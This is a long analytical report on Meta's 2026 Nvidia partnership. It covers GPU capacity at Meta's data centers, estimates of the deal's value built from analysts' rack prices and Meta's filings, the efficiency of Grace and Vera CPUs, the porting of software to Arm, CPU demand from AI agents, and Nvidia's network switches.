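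Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will be much bigger. In July 2026, Meta raised its planned investment there from $10 billion to $50 billion for a 5-gigawatt campus (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). The original plan was for 2 gigawatts (ServerNews, 2026, *5 ГВт за $50 млрд*), but Zuckerberg had already said a year earlier that Hyperion would reach 5 gigawatts "over several years".

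At full size, Hyperion could run two million Rubin GPUs by Nvidia's planning figure, or nearly 2.8 million Blackwells at Meta's existing ratio of GPUs to power. Prometheus, at one gigawatt, could run only 400,000 to 550,000 GPUs. So most of the capacity for "millions" of GPUs has to come from Hyperion's later stages, Meta's many smaller sites or other companies' buildings. Meta also buys AI chips from Nvidia's rivals, and those chips draw on the same electricity supply.

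### Capacity that Meta rents

In February, Nvidia promised a "unified architecture" across Meta's data centers and those of Nvidia Cloud Partners, cloud companies that build with Nvidia's hardware and reference designs. TechInformed noted that Nvidia didn't disclose how the systems would be divided between Meta's data centers and the partners'.

Meta should be able to run the same software in its own data centers and its partners'. Its engineers spend months adapting a model to a particular machine, such as by deciding which parts should share NVLink. If a partner offers the same 72-GPU system, Meta can move work there without repeating all of this work. It can also rent capacity sooner than it could build it, or rent extra for a temporary need.

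"Unified" probably means that the locations would share the GPU generation, the NVLink group of 72 and Nvidia's programming tools, but wouldn't be identical. Catalina has twice the usual number of CPUs and its own rack design, whereas a cloud company is more likely to buy a standard rack that it can also offer to other customers. Nvidia hasn't published a more precise definition.

Meta is known to rent Nvidia capacity from two partners, the American company CoreWeave and Amsterdam-based Nebius. It signed multibillion-dollar contracts with both in late 2025. In June 2026 it also agreed to take about 1.6 gigawatts of AI computing power from Crusoe at sites in Texas and Missouri, according to *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026). That is enough for 640,000 to 890,000 Nvidia GPUs, depending on the generation. But Crusoe also runs AMD chips, so the full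 1.6 gigawatts should not be counted toward the Nvidia deal.

If Nvidia's "millions" includes GPUs that Meta rents under these contracts, Meta doesn't need to find 4 or 5 gigawatts at its own sites. But CoreWeave could later rent its GPUs to another customer, so Meta would have less lasting control over them than over those at Prometheus.

### Rubin deliveries by December 2026

Meta already had Blackwell systems in February and has added many since. Prometheus runs two Nvidia platforms, Catalina and another that is presumably based on the GB300. It is hard to say how many of these GPUs count toward the partnership, because Meta installed some before the announcement.

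Rubin's timing is easier to establish. In July 2026 there were rumors that the later Kyber racks might slip from 2027 to 2028, but that delay wouldn't affect the systems Nvidia promised Meta in February. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia called its roadmap "intact" and that Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but didn't address the Kyber rumors.

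By August Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin systems and expected to sell $20 billion of them in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that it met that forecast. Rubin made up nearly a fifth of data center revenue in its first quarter on sale, so there is little sign of a general delay.

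Ian Buck of Nvidia said on December 1 that the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 Rubin GPUs, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24. At 72,000 a month, two million Rubin GPUs would take Nvidia's entire output for almost 28 months, and Meta has to share that output with Nvidia's other customers. If Meta received 15% of the racks, around the upper estimate of its share of Nvidia's revenue, it would get about 11,000 GPUs a month. Nvidia is still increasing production, but either the rate has to rise a great deal or Blackwell GPUs have to make up much of the "millions".

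Meta hasn't reported having a Rubin cluster in use. On October 19, Lee and colleagues wrote that a platform based on the Vera Rubin NVL72 was "arriving soon" at Prometheus. In its November results, Nvidia said only that Meta was planning an expanded deployment. Meta may have received some racks without announcing them, since it usually describes its clusters months after it builds them.

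## How much is the deal worth?

Neither Nvidia nor Meta has disclosed a price. Press estimates range from "billions" of dollars to $50 billion, but at analysts' published rack prices, two million GPUs would cost at least $83 billion and possibly more than $200 billion. Meta's firm orders may total much less.

### The published estimates

The phrase "tens of billions" comes mostly from Ben Bajarin, a chip analyst who runs the consultancy Creative Strategies. In CNBC's *Meta expands Nvidia deal to use millions of AI chips* (2026), he said the deal was "certainly in the tens of billions of dollars" and would take a good portion of Meta's capital expenditure. CNBC gave no calculation for the figure and did not say how many years it covers.

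Other outlets repeated the figure less carefully. Axios' *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026) presented the estimate as a commitment, describing Meta as "committing to spend tens of billions of dollars". Axios named no source for the figure and noted later in the article that the companies had not disclosed the financial details. SiliconANGLE used "billions" in one paragraph and "tens of billions", from unnamed analysts, in another. The Decoder attributed "billions" to Bajarin and "tens of billions" to the technology site The Register. The lower figure may come from Bajarin's interview with the Financial Times, which The Decoder also quotes, but CNBC's direct quotation is better evidence of what Bajarin thought.

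The $50 billion figure appeared within days. Scholar (2026) gave it as the deal's maximum potential value in *ii Tech Focus*, a column for the British investment platform interactive investor. *Silicon Giants Unite* gives the same maximum and roughly calculates that one million GPUs, at a little over $3.5 million per rack of 72, cost about $48 billion. The arithmetic is right, but two million GPUs would cost about $97 billion at the same rack price, so $50 billion is too low to be a maximum.

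### What a rack costs

Nvidia has never confirmed list prices for its NVL72 racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. All available prices come from bank analysts, unnamed sources or rumor.

When Nvidia and Meta announced the deal, the investing site Parameter (2026) reported that HSBC estimated the price of a GB300 rack at about $3 million, and that Susquehanna analyst Christopher Rolland expected Rubin hardware to sell for roughly 40% more. Together these imply a price of about $4.2 million for a Vera Rubin rack, although the two estimates come from different firms.

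Later estimates are much higher. In a May 22, 2026 report, Howard Kao of Morgan Stanley put the price of a Vera Rubin rack at about $7.8 million and a GB300 rack at about $4 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026). The GB300 figure is close to the $3.7 million to $4 million that Lockwood lists as a rumor.

Part of the increase comes from memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* gives Morgan Stanley's breakdown, in which each Rubin GPU costs $55,000 and each Vera CPU $5,000. The rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs therefore cost $4.14 million, a little over half its price. Memory and storage account for about $2 million, more than five times as much as in a GB300 rack. The new rack has three times as much CPU memory and comes with about $1 million of flash storage, and memory prices have risen steeply. A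 cloud company that bought the memory modules itself would pay about $6.7 million for the rest of the rack.

The deal's value could also depend on when the chips are delivered. The investment bank Bernstein expects the price of HBM4, the fast memory attached to Rubin GPUs, to triple to $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the 20.7 terabytes in a rack would cost about $1.1 million. It isn't public whether Meta's agreement fixes prices or lets Nvidia pass such increases on.

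| Estimate from | GB300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HSBC, with Susquehanna's 40% for Rubin | $3 million | $4.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley | $4 million | $7.8 million |
| Unnamed industry source | $6 million to $6.5 million | $5 million to $7 million |
| Bernstein, at 2027 memory prices | Not available | $9.1 million |

The unnamed source who spoke to Tom's Hardware gave a much higher GB300 price than anyone else. The source was describing a version set up for inference, and warned that many other quotes were manufacturers' prices without a proper warranty. Some of the difference in price may therefore come from what is included with the rack.

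Nvidia's sales are some evidence for the higher Rubin prices. If Nvidia had shipped about 1,000 racks a month, its December rate, throughout the quarter that ended in October, its $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales would come to about $6.7 million per rack. It probably shipped fewer because production was only starting, which would make the price per rack higher. If racks sold for $4.2 million each, Nvidia would have needed to ship almost 4,800 in those three months. The comparison is rough because the $20 billion may include networking equipment or Rubin GPUs in other kinds of server.

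### The cost of two million GPUs

The calculation itself is short:

cost = (number of GPUs ÷ 72) × price per rack

Two million GPUs fill about 27,800 racks. The racks cost about $83 billion at HSBC's price of $3 million each, and about $117 billion at $4.2 million each. At Morgan Stanley's prices, they cost $111 billion if all are GB300s and $217 billion if all are Vera Rubins.

Neither company has disclosed the mix. An even split at Morgan Stanley's prices comes to $164 billion, which is reasonable only as a starting point. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

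| Assumption | Total cost |
| --- | --- |
| Two million GPUs, half GB300 and half Rubin, at Morgan Stanley's prices | $164 billion |
| Three million GPUs | $246 billion |
| One million GPUs, if Nvidia was counting dies | $82 billion |
| HSBC's and Susquehanna's prices | $100 billion |
| Bernstein's price for the Rubin half | $182 billion |
| A 20% discount on everything | $131 billion |
| Meta had already ordered 500,000 of the GB300 GPUs before February | $136 billion in new orders |
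| Meta rents a quarter of the GPUs of each type | $123 billion in purchases, plus rent |

The deal's value depends most on the number of GPUs and the price of a Rubin rack. Meta seems likely to get a discount because it is such a large customer, but the discount would have to reach about 40% to bring the starting figure below $100 billion. Morgan Stanley's estimate is for the biggest cloud companies, so it may already include their usual discount.

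Renting is harder to value. Meta's rent has to cover the provider's building, electricity and profit as well as the racks. Meta might spend less than the purchase price if it stops renting before the chips wear out, or more if it rents them for years.

None of these totals include the Grace-only servers or the Spectrum-X switches that connect the racks to one another, though the companies announced both. The buildings and power supply would cost extra.

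Meta's bill is also larger than Nvidia's revenue from the deal, because server makers and other suppliers take a share, though it is unclear how much. Morgan Stanley estimates that the GPUs and CPUs alone account for 53% of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, and Nvidia also sells the NVLink switches and other parts. It reportedly plans to deliver compute trays, the server units that slide into the rack, already assembled. These could make up about 90% of a server's cost, according to Tom's Hardware.

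Bajarin's "tens of billions" may still have been a fair description of the deal in February. Even $83 billion fits the phrase, and analysts were then working with lower rack prices. Bajarin may also have meant orders for the first year or two, not the full cost of every GPU the partnership might eventually "enable".

### A check against Nvidia's revenue

Bloomberg reported in February that Meta would deploy the chips "over the next few years". Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January. Bloomberg estimated Meta's share at 9%, which comes to $19.4 billion a year. Three years at that rate would total $58 billion, again in the tens of billions.

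Nvidia's revenue has since grown to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, or $463 billion a year at that rate. A 9% share of that would be worth about $42 billion a year, and a 15% share, around the upper estimate of Meta's, would be worth $69 billion.

The table shows how many years Meta would take to spend three of the totals above.

| Meta's annual spending with Nvidia | $83 billion | $117 billion | $164 billion |
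| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $19.4 billion (9% of fiscal 2026 revenue) | 4.3 years | 6.0 years | 8.4 years |
| $42 billion (9% of the October pace) | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| $69 billion (15% of the October pace) | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

At Meta's old rate of spending, $164 billion would take more than eight years to spend, and Nvidia would have replaced both Blackwell and Rubin long before the end. At the October pace, it would take two to four years, which is consistent with Bloomberg's description. The true times would be somewhat shorter because part of each total goes to companies other than Nvidia, but Meta's spending with Nvidia also pays for things outside the totals, such as network equipment, which would lengthen them.

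Nvidia's forecast of more than $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through 2027 suggests a similar range. If Meta accounts for 9% to 15% of that, it would spend $90 billion to $150 billion, including what it bought in the year before the announcement. To spend $164 billion on new Nvidia hardware by the end of 2027, Meta would probably have to account for a larger share of Nvidia's revenue, or Nvidia would have to beat its forecast comfortably.

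### Meta's purchase commitments

Meta's quarterly filings are the closest thing to a public record of its orders. The non-cancelable commitments listed there have almost doubled since the first filing after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Non-cancelable commitments | Part due in 2027 | Leases not yet started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 31 | $237.7 billion | $47.7 billion | $182.9 billion |
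| June 30 | $349.3 billion | $81.7 billion | $279.0 billion |
| September 30 | $454.5 billion | $121.4 billion | $355.7 billion |

The March figures are from Meta, and the June totals are from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. In *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026), Rijo found the September commitments in Meta's filing and described most as tied to AI infrastructure. The later amounts due in 2027 are from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

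Headlines in October gave a larger number, $825 billion. That total combines the commitments, the leases, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy if the provider can't sell it to other customers. The leases mostly cover data centers and space in other companies' data centers, so they are a poor guide to chip orders.

According to the March filing, Meta's commitments to all suppliers through the end of 2027 came to about $90 billion. Two million GPUs at HSBC's price would have used up $83 billion, leaving only about $7 billion for cloud contracts, construction and headsets. Meta had therefore almost certainly not placed a non-cancelable order for two million GPUs to be paid for by the end of 2027. It may have ordered fewer, agreed to pay for some of them later, or kept the right to cancel.

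Meta has since signed many more contracts, and the amount due in 2027 rose by about $74 billion between March and September. Some of that increase is very likely for Nvidia hardware, since its Rubin chips went on sale in the same period. But Meta still doesn't split the total by supplier. The total also covers electricity for data centers, according to InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, and servers could contain chips from AMD or another supplier.

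The total is also incomplete. Some contracts have variable amounts, and Meta counts only the minimum it can determine, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A $10 billion order for Nvidia racks might appear in the filing as a commitment to a server manufacturer or as part of a cloud contract. If Meta can still cancel the order, the filing wouldn't include it.

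## Why is Meta buying Nvidia CPUs without GPUs?

Meta seems to be buying Grace CPUs mainly to save electricity. Power limits its AI data centers, so every megawatt it saves on web servers and databases can go to GPUs. AI agents are another reason to buy CPUs, because they browse the web and run code, but this explains Meta's interest in Vera better than its use of Grace.

### What "Grace-only" means

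Until January 2026, Nvidia sold its Grace CPU almost exclusively in modules that also contained a GPU, according to The Decoder. In those machines, Grace mostly prepares data and passes it to the GPUs. In a server without GPUs, Grace runs the entire workload, as an Intel or AMD processor would.

Meta wasn't the first to run such servers. For *NVIDIA Vera*, Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026) tested Grace on Isambard 3, a supercomputer in Bristol, England, that has 384 servers with two Grace CPUs each. Nvidia's claim of a "first" for Meta therefore depends on the word "large-scale".

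Nvidia said its work with Meta was continuing and served production applications. *DCPerf* (Su, Dhanotia and colleagues, 2025) described Meta's fleet as millions of servers in more than 30 regions, running thousands of different workloads. The February announcement didn't specify which of these workloads run on Grace.

### How Grace works

Grace has 72 cores, each of which can run its own program. Arm designed the cores, called Neoverse V2, and Nvidia designed the rest of the chip. *Microarchitectural comparison and in-core modeling of state-of-the-art CPUs* (2024) found that the cores ran at a steady 3.4 gigahertz in all of its tests, whereas the Intel chip in the same comparison is rated for 2.0 to 3.8 gigahertz.

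Nvidia sells its Grace CPU in two forms. The Superchip joins two CPUs in one module with 144 cores and up to 960 gigabytes of memory, and the CPUs and memory together need 500 watts, according to Nvidia's *Grace Performance Tuning Guide*. A link of 900 gigabytes a second connects the two CPUs, according to a 2023 Nvidia datasheet. The C1 is a single Grace CPU for smaller servers, and Nvidia lists storage, telecoms and cloud computing among its uses. The February announcement didn't specify which form Meta uses.

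Grace's most unusual feature is its memory, LPDDR5X, a low-power type developed for phones and laptops. It runs at a low voltage and sits close to the processor, so moving each bit takes less energy. NVIDIA claims that it uses a fifth of the energy of conventional server memory and delivers up to 500 gigabytes a second to each CPU. Moore and colleagues measured 449 gigabytes a second, compared with 332 for a version of AMD's recent "Turin" CPU offered by Amazon's cloud.

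Performance per watt is the amount of work a machine does for each unit of energy. Reading 1,000 gigabytes from memory would take Grace about 2.2 seconds and the AMD chip about 3.0. If both drew the same power, Grace would use 26% less energy, and it would save more if it also drew less power.

The cores share this bandwidth through an on-chip network that can carry 3.2 terabytes a second between the two halves of the chip. A few busy cores can therefore use bandwidth that idle ones don't need. In the Bristol tests, 12 of the 72 cores reached about 286 gigabytes a second, nearly two-thirds of the full amount. AMD's chip did slightly better with 12 cores, but only because the testers spread the work carefully across its several dies. On Grace, which has a single die, the choice of cores made no difference.

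This design suits programs that read a lot of data and do little arithmetic on it, such as databases and graph searches. It helps much less if a program's data fits in the small, fast caches next to the cores, or if the program spends most of its time on arithmetic.

### Claims and tests of performance per watt

Nvidia's strongest published claim is for graph analytics. Nvidia reported that a Grace Superchip had more than twice the performance and three times the energy efficiency of AMD's EPYC 9654 on breadth-first search, which explores a network, such as a web of friendships, one step at a time. On K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups, it claims more than twice the energy efficiency of the same AMD chip.

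Nvidia and the software company Ansys have made a similar claim about crash simulations. *A Deeper Look at Grace*, from Bajarin's consultancy, Creative Strategies, reported that a Grace Superchip roughly matched the speed of Intel and AMD systems while delivering more than twice their performance per watt. But AMD's EPYC 9654 dates from 2022, and Meta could now buy a newer AMD chip.

The evidence about Meta's own software comes mostly from Ian Buck of Nvidia, who said that Grace can deliver twice the performance per watt on back-end work such as databases. Tom's Hardware reported the same remarks as gains of "up to" two times on "certain workloads", so the figure can't be assumed to apply to everything Meta runs. In his published remarks, Buck doesn't identify the CPU that Grace was compared with.

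Arm and Meta made a more modest claim in a joint announcement in October 2025. They promised higher performance and lower power consumption than x86 for ranking and recommendations, but only "performance-per-watt parity" across Meta's infrastructure. Parity presumably means matching x86, in which case Meta's average gain could be far below twofold.

Independent tests support the claim that Grace uses little power. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) measured a peak average of about 500 watts for Grace and 1,000 for a machine with Intel's Sapphire Rapids CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Grace Superchip loses to Intel Sapphire Rapids in HPC performance benchmarks* covered scientific tests in which Grace was often slower but was more efficient in all but one comparison. The article based efficiency on the chips' rated power, which can differ from what they actually draw.

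Moore and colleagues tested Grace against newer rivals. The table shows each rival's speed relative to Grace, so a figure above 1 means the rival was faster. The AMD and Intel chips in these tests have 96 cores each. Granite Rapids is the Intel generation after Sapphire Rapids and its refresh.

| Test | AMD Turin | Intel Granite Rapids | Nvidia Vera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.74 | 1.23 | 2.42 |
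| CASTEP (properties of materials) | 1.63 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
| CP2K (forces between atoms) | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.68 |

Across six scientific applications, Granite Rapids was on average 1.72 times as fast as Grace. Grace beat both x86 chips on one arithmetic test, but that result may not mean much, because the x86 chips were busy only 53% to 61% of the time and the researchers couldn't find out why.

The researchers compared speed, not energy use, but their results put a rough limit on Grace's efficiency advantage. Half a Superchip uses about 250 watts, including memory. The Intel chip was 1.72 times as fast, so it would match Grace's efficiency if it and its memory used 430 watts. Grace would be twice as efficient only if they used 860 watts. Intel rates the top chips in this family at 500 watts before memory, so Grace is probably more efficient in this kind of work, but by much less than a factor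 of two.

Meta built its own benchmarks because its programs differ from scientific codes. It released them as DCPerf, a suite that imitates the software in large data centers (Meta, 2024). According to sysdesign-wiki, Meta had already adapted the benchmarks to both x86 and Arm. Results for Grace on DCPerf would be better evidence than any of the tests above.

### A worked example

Suppose Meta has 10,000 x86 servers that draw 1,000 watts each, or 10 megawatts in total. It replaces them with Grace servers that draw 500 watts each and do the same total work. The new power requirement is:

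new power = old power ÷ gain in performance per watt

The number of servers follows from dividing that by 500 watts.

| Gain in performance per watt | Power needed | Power saved | Grace servers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 times | 5.0 megawatts | 5.0 megawatts | 10,000 |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 megawatts | 3.3 megawatts | 13,300 |
| 1.3 times | 7.7 megawatts | 2.3 megawatts | 15,400 |
| None | 10.0 megawatts | None | 20,000 |

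Even if Grace does twice as much work per watt, as Nvidia claims, Meta saves power but needs just as many servers, because each Grace machine does the same work as the one it replaces. At 1.3 times the work per watt, Meta still saves 2.3 megawatts but has to buy, house and connect 50% more servers, which could easily cost more than the saved power is worth.

For a company with more money than power, the main benefit of saving 5 megawatts is being able to run more GPUs. At the ratio of GPUs to power in Meta's existing Blackwell site, 5 megawatts would run about 2,800 more GPUs, which would cost around $150 million at Morgan Stanley's price for GB300 racks. The electricity itself costs about $2.6 million a year at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, or $263 for each of the original servers. Meta can only run the extra GPUs if the power is somewhere that GPUs can use it, though it has already emptied five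 ordinary data centers to make room for a GPU cluster.

### Moving software from x86 to Arm

Meta has to adapt, or port, its x86 programs before they can run on Grace. The best public account of such a move is Google's *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyzes 38,156 commits, or recorded changes to Google's code, which together touched about 700,000 lines.

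The engineers expected adapting the program code to be the hard part, but only 1% of the commits dealt mainly with that. 84% changed build and configuration files, which specify how Google's systems assemble a program and where they run it. Often almost nothing in a package compiled for Arm until simple fixes to a few shared libraries got much of it working.

Google takes each package through the same steps:

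1. Run its tests on Arm and fix whatever fails.
2. Set up automatic testing on both kinds of chip, so that later changes don't break either version.
3. Configure releases to include an Arm version.
4. Run it on some Arm machines and check its speed and stability.
5. Allow Google's scheduling software to place it on Arm machines in normal use.

Some of the bugs are subtle. An x86 chip makes one core's changes to memory visible to other cores in a fairly strict order, while Arm permits more reordering, so a program that lacks a necessary lock can work for years on x86 and then fail on Arm. Other programs used instructions that only x86 has, or ran out of memory on Arm because their memory limits suited x86. Some tests failed because they required exactly equal results from decimal arithmetic, which can differ slightly between chips.

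Google also has to run two fleets at once, so it builds and tests most programs twice. Some of the combined releases were too big for its distribution system. If only a few services can use the Arm machines, many of those machines sit idle. Google's 50 largest internal users account for only about 60% of its computing, so porting just the biggest programs wasn't enough.

Google hasn't needed to port everything, either. Ranganathan and Dobson reported in a December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (2025) that Google had ported about 60,000 of its more than 100,000 packages, and that the ported packages account for around 75% of its server CPU cycles. AI is making the rest easier to port. Google's automated tool now fixes 73.5% of the failed tests in an evaluation set, up from 30% a year earlier.

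A company without Google's unified systems may have more work to do before it can start porting its applications. Uber found that every layer of its infrastructure was tied to x86, so it had to start by rebuilding the operating system image for its servers.

Meta has published much less about its own port. Its October 2025 announcement with Arm described tuning PyTorch, the framework Meta uses to build AI models, and FBGEMM, a library for multiplying tables of numbers. Part of this work involves making such code use Arm's vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, according to Briefly's *Meta and Arm partner to optimize AI software for Nvidia CPUs*.

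Meta engineer Paul Saab gave the only figure for the size of the effort, in a LinkedIn post described by btw.media. He recalled starting the Arm port with five engineers in 2022 and put the number at roughly 1,000 by 2026. If all of them worked on it full time and cost $500,000 a year each, the port would cost $500 million a year. At a saving of $263 a server, Meta would have to replace 1.9 million servers to recover that through lower electricity bills alone. Many of the 1,000 probably work on it only part time, but a smaller company would still struggle to justify such a project.

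Meta would need Arm versions of much of its software even without Grace-only servers, because the CPUs in its Blackwell and Rubin racks are also Arm chips. The same porting work helps it use Amazon's Graviton CPUs and the data center CPU it is developing with Arm (Meta, 2026). Once Meta has ported its software, adding another Arm chip is much easier, which may partly explain the timing of the Grace-only deployment.

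### Vera

Vera replaces Arm's core design with one of Nvidia's own, called Olympus. The chip has 88 cores and can run 176 threads, or streams of instructions, at once. Moore and colleagues tested an early sample that Nvidia lent them.

| Per CPU | Grace | Vera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cores | 72 Arm Neoverse V2 | 88 Nvidia Olympus |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| Vector units per core | 4 | 6 |
| Theoretical memory bandwidth | 546 gigabytes a second | 1,229 gigabytes a second |
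| Measured memory bandwidth | 449 gigabytes a second | 1,088 gigabytes a second |
| Maximum memory | 480 gigabytes | 1.5 terabytes |

When two threads share an Intel core, they compete for the same execution units. Vera gives each thread its own half of nearly everything in the core except the caches. Each thread runs slower than it would alone, but the core can do more in total when a single thread would leave parts of it idle. In a neutron simulation that spends much of its time waiting for memory, running a second thread on each core made Vera 1.91 times as fast. In another test, it cut performance to 0.61 times the single-thread level because the two threads kept displacing each other's data from the cache.

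Vera was on average 1.89 times as fast as Grace in the six scientific applications and beat the AMD and Intel chips in most tests, but it lost in the programs that relied most on arithmetic. AMD's chip was 2.38 times as fast as Vera in a program that fits drug molecules to proteins, and Intel's was 1.65 times as fast in GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Vera also had the slowest access to main memory of the four chips when the data didn't fit in its caches and it couldn't predict which data the program would need next.

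Vera's efficiency is less clear than its speed. The sample had a power limit equivalent to 450 watts, 1.8 times Grace's 250. If both chips ran at their limits, Vera would do only about 5% more scientific work per watt than Grace, though its advantage would be larger on programs that depend on memory bandwidth. Actual power use may differ from these limits, and the two limits may not cover the same components, so the comparison is only a reason to be cautious about how much power Meta would save by moving from Grace to Vera.

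Nvidia makes larger claims for agents. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Coutand (2026) wrote that Vera runs 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU, and runs agents twice as fast as a different chip, the most energy-efficient x86 CPU. Nvidia didn't say how Vera compares with the most energy-efficient chip in agents per watt, the comparison that would matter most to a buyer short of power.

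Other companies have begun using Vera on its own. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reported in October that Oracle's cloud was offering it. The cloud company Modal found in internal tests that Vera had twice the throughput of Intel and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*, but it is also keeping x86 servers.

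### Do AI agents need more CPUs?

Agents such as Muse alternate between running a model on GPUs and running tools on CPUs. Each request from the model to use a tool is a tool call. To fix a bug, for instance, the model may call tools that read a file, search a database or run the program's tests.

An agent can make many such calls in one task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents tend to read and search early in a task, while running commands and editing files often make up 70% to 90% of tool calls by the last quarter. When a call fails, the agent may have to diagnose the problem and try again, which adds work for both the CPU and the GPU.

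*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the waiting time comes from tools. The researchers ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with an Intel CPU and a slower GPU, the other with a Grace CPU and a faster GPU. The table shows the share of total time spent on tools in four of the agents' tasks.

| Task | Intel CPU, slower GPU | Grace CPU, faster GPU |
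| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions from a large document collection | 81% to 83% | Up to 89% |
| Modeling heavy molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Writing and running code | 25% to 38% | Up to 65% |
| Math with an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The researchers concluded that with a faster GPU, the CPU accounts for a larger share of the delay. That makes sense, since a Rubin GPU would shorten the time the model takes on each task and leave the time the tools take unchanged. But the two machines also had different CPUs, so some of the change for coding may come from the Grace CPU running the code more slowly.

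These shares probably overstate the case for Meta. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3 405B, and a larger model would take more of the total time. Some of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs. The math agent spent most of its time on the model even with the faster GPU. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) likewise found that the slowest part depends on the request, the model, the tools and the hardware, so no single percentage describes all agents.

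A long wait also doesn't necessarily mean that a CPU is busy. An agent that waits ten seconds for a website uses almost no computing power during that time. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that an agent's total delay is only loosely related to its demand for local hardware. But *AgentLens* (2026) found that tools use CPUs heavily when they run, even though they run only occasionally. In several popular agent frameworks, nearly every tool call kept more than one core busy on average.

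As a rough estimate, if one million agents are active at once and each runs tools 10% of the time on two cores, they would need 200,000 cores, or about 2,300 Vera CPUs. Meta also gives every Muse agent its own virtual machine, which takes up memory even while the agent waits. At 4 gigabytes each, a million virtual machines would need 4,000 terabytes, which is the maximum memory of about 2,700 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA sells a rack with up to 256 Vera CPUs, so Meta would need 10 or 11 racks.

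Meta would need about 270,000 Vera CPUs to run 100 million agents at once, and these would draw around 120 megawatts at 450 watts each. That would be a huge CPU order, but it would use only about 3% of the power that two million GPUs need. The true number of CPUs could be several times higher or lower, depending on how much memory each agent uses and how often it runs tools. Training adds to the demand, because agents practice by running code in many isolated test environments.

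Agents increase the need for CPUs, but they may not need Vera in particular. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) varied the features of a CPU in eight experiments and found that core frequency affected agents' speed most, while the delay in reaching memory had little effect. Vera's biggest measured advantage is memory bandwidth. That could still help when hundreds of agents share one CPU, but an x86 chip with fast cores might serve a single agent just as well.

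The timing also suggests that Grace and Vera serve different purposes. Meta was already working on Grace for production applications in February, two months before it introduced the first Muse model. In October, NVIDIA linked Meta's planned expansion of Vera to "next-generation AI agents".

### How many Grace and Vera servers does Meta have?

Neither company has published the number of servers of either kind. Nvidia's term "large-scale" implies many more than the 384 in Isambard 3, but that could still be a small share of Meta's millions of servers.

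Meta has many Grace CPUs in its GPU racks, but these don't count toward the Grace-only deployment. At Nvidia's usual ratio of one CPU to two GPUs, Meta's site with 83,000 GPUs would have about 41,500 Grace CPUs. Catalina racks have one CPU per GPU.

Amazon has announced that Meta will use tens of millions of its Graviton cores. Even ten million cores would match the core count of about 139,000 Grace CPUs. Grace may therefore be a fairly small part of Meta's Arm fleet, despite its prominence in the February announcement.

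There is even less evidence for Vera. The trials Buck mentioned in February presumably used test hardware. When Nvidia later delivered the first Vera CPU systems, it named Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle's cloud and SpaceXAI as the recipients. Meta may have received some since. According to The Decoder, Meta has committed to buying standalone Vera CPUs and plans to deploy them in 2027, though Nvidia called this only a potential deployment in its February release.

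## What do Nvidia's Ethernet switches do in Meta's network?

Nvidia's Spectrum switches carry data between GPUs that are too far apart to share NVLink. Together with Nvidia's network cards, they spread each transfer over many cables, so that large transfers don't crowd onto one cable while others sit idle. Meta runs these switches with its own software, alongside switches that use Broadcom and Cisco chips. It could replace Nvidia's switches fairly easily, but replacing the network cards would be harder.

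### Flow collisions

During training, GPUs exchange data in synchronized operations called collectives. The slowest transfer in a collective holds up the whole job, as Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues (2026) noted in *MetaRoCE*, a post by Meta engineers. The transfers are short. Sending 10 megabytes at 800 gigabits a second takes 100 microseconds, so a 20-microsecond wait in a queue makes that transfer 20% longer.

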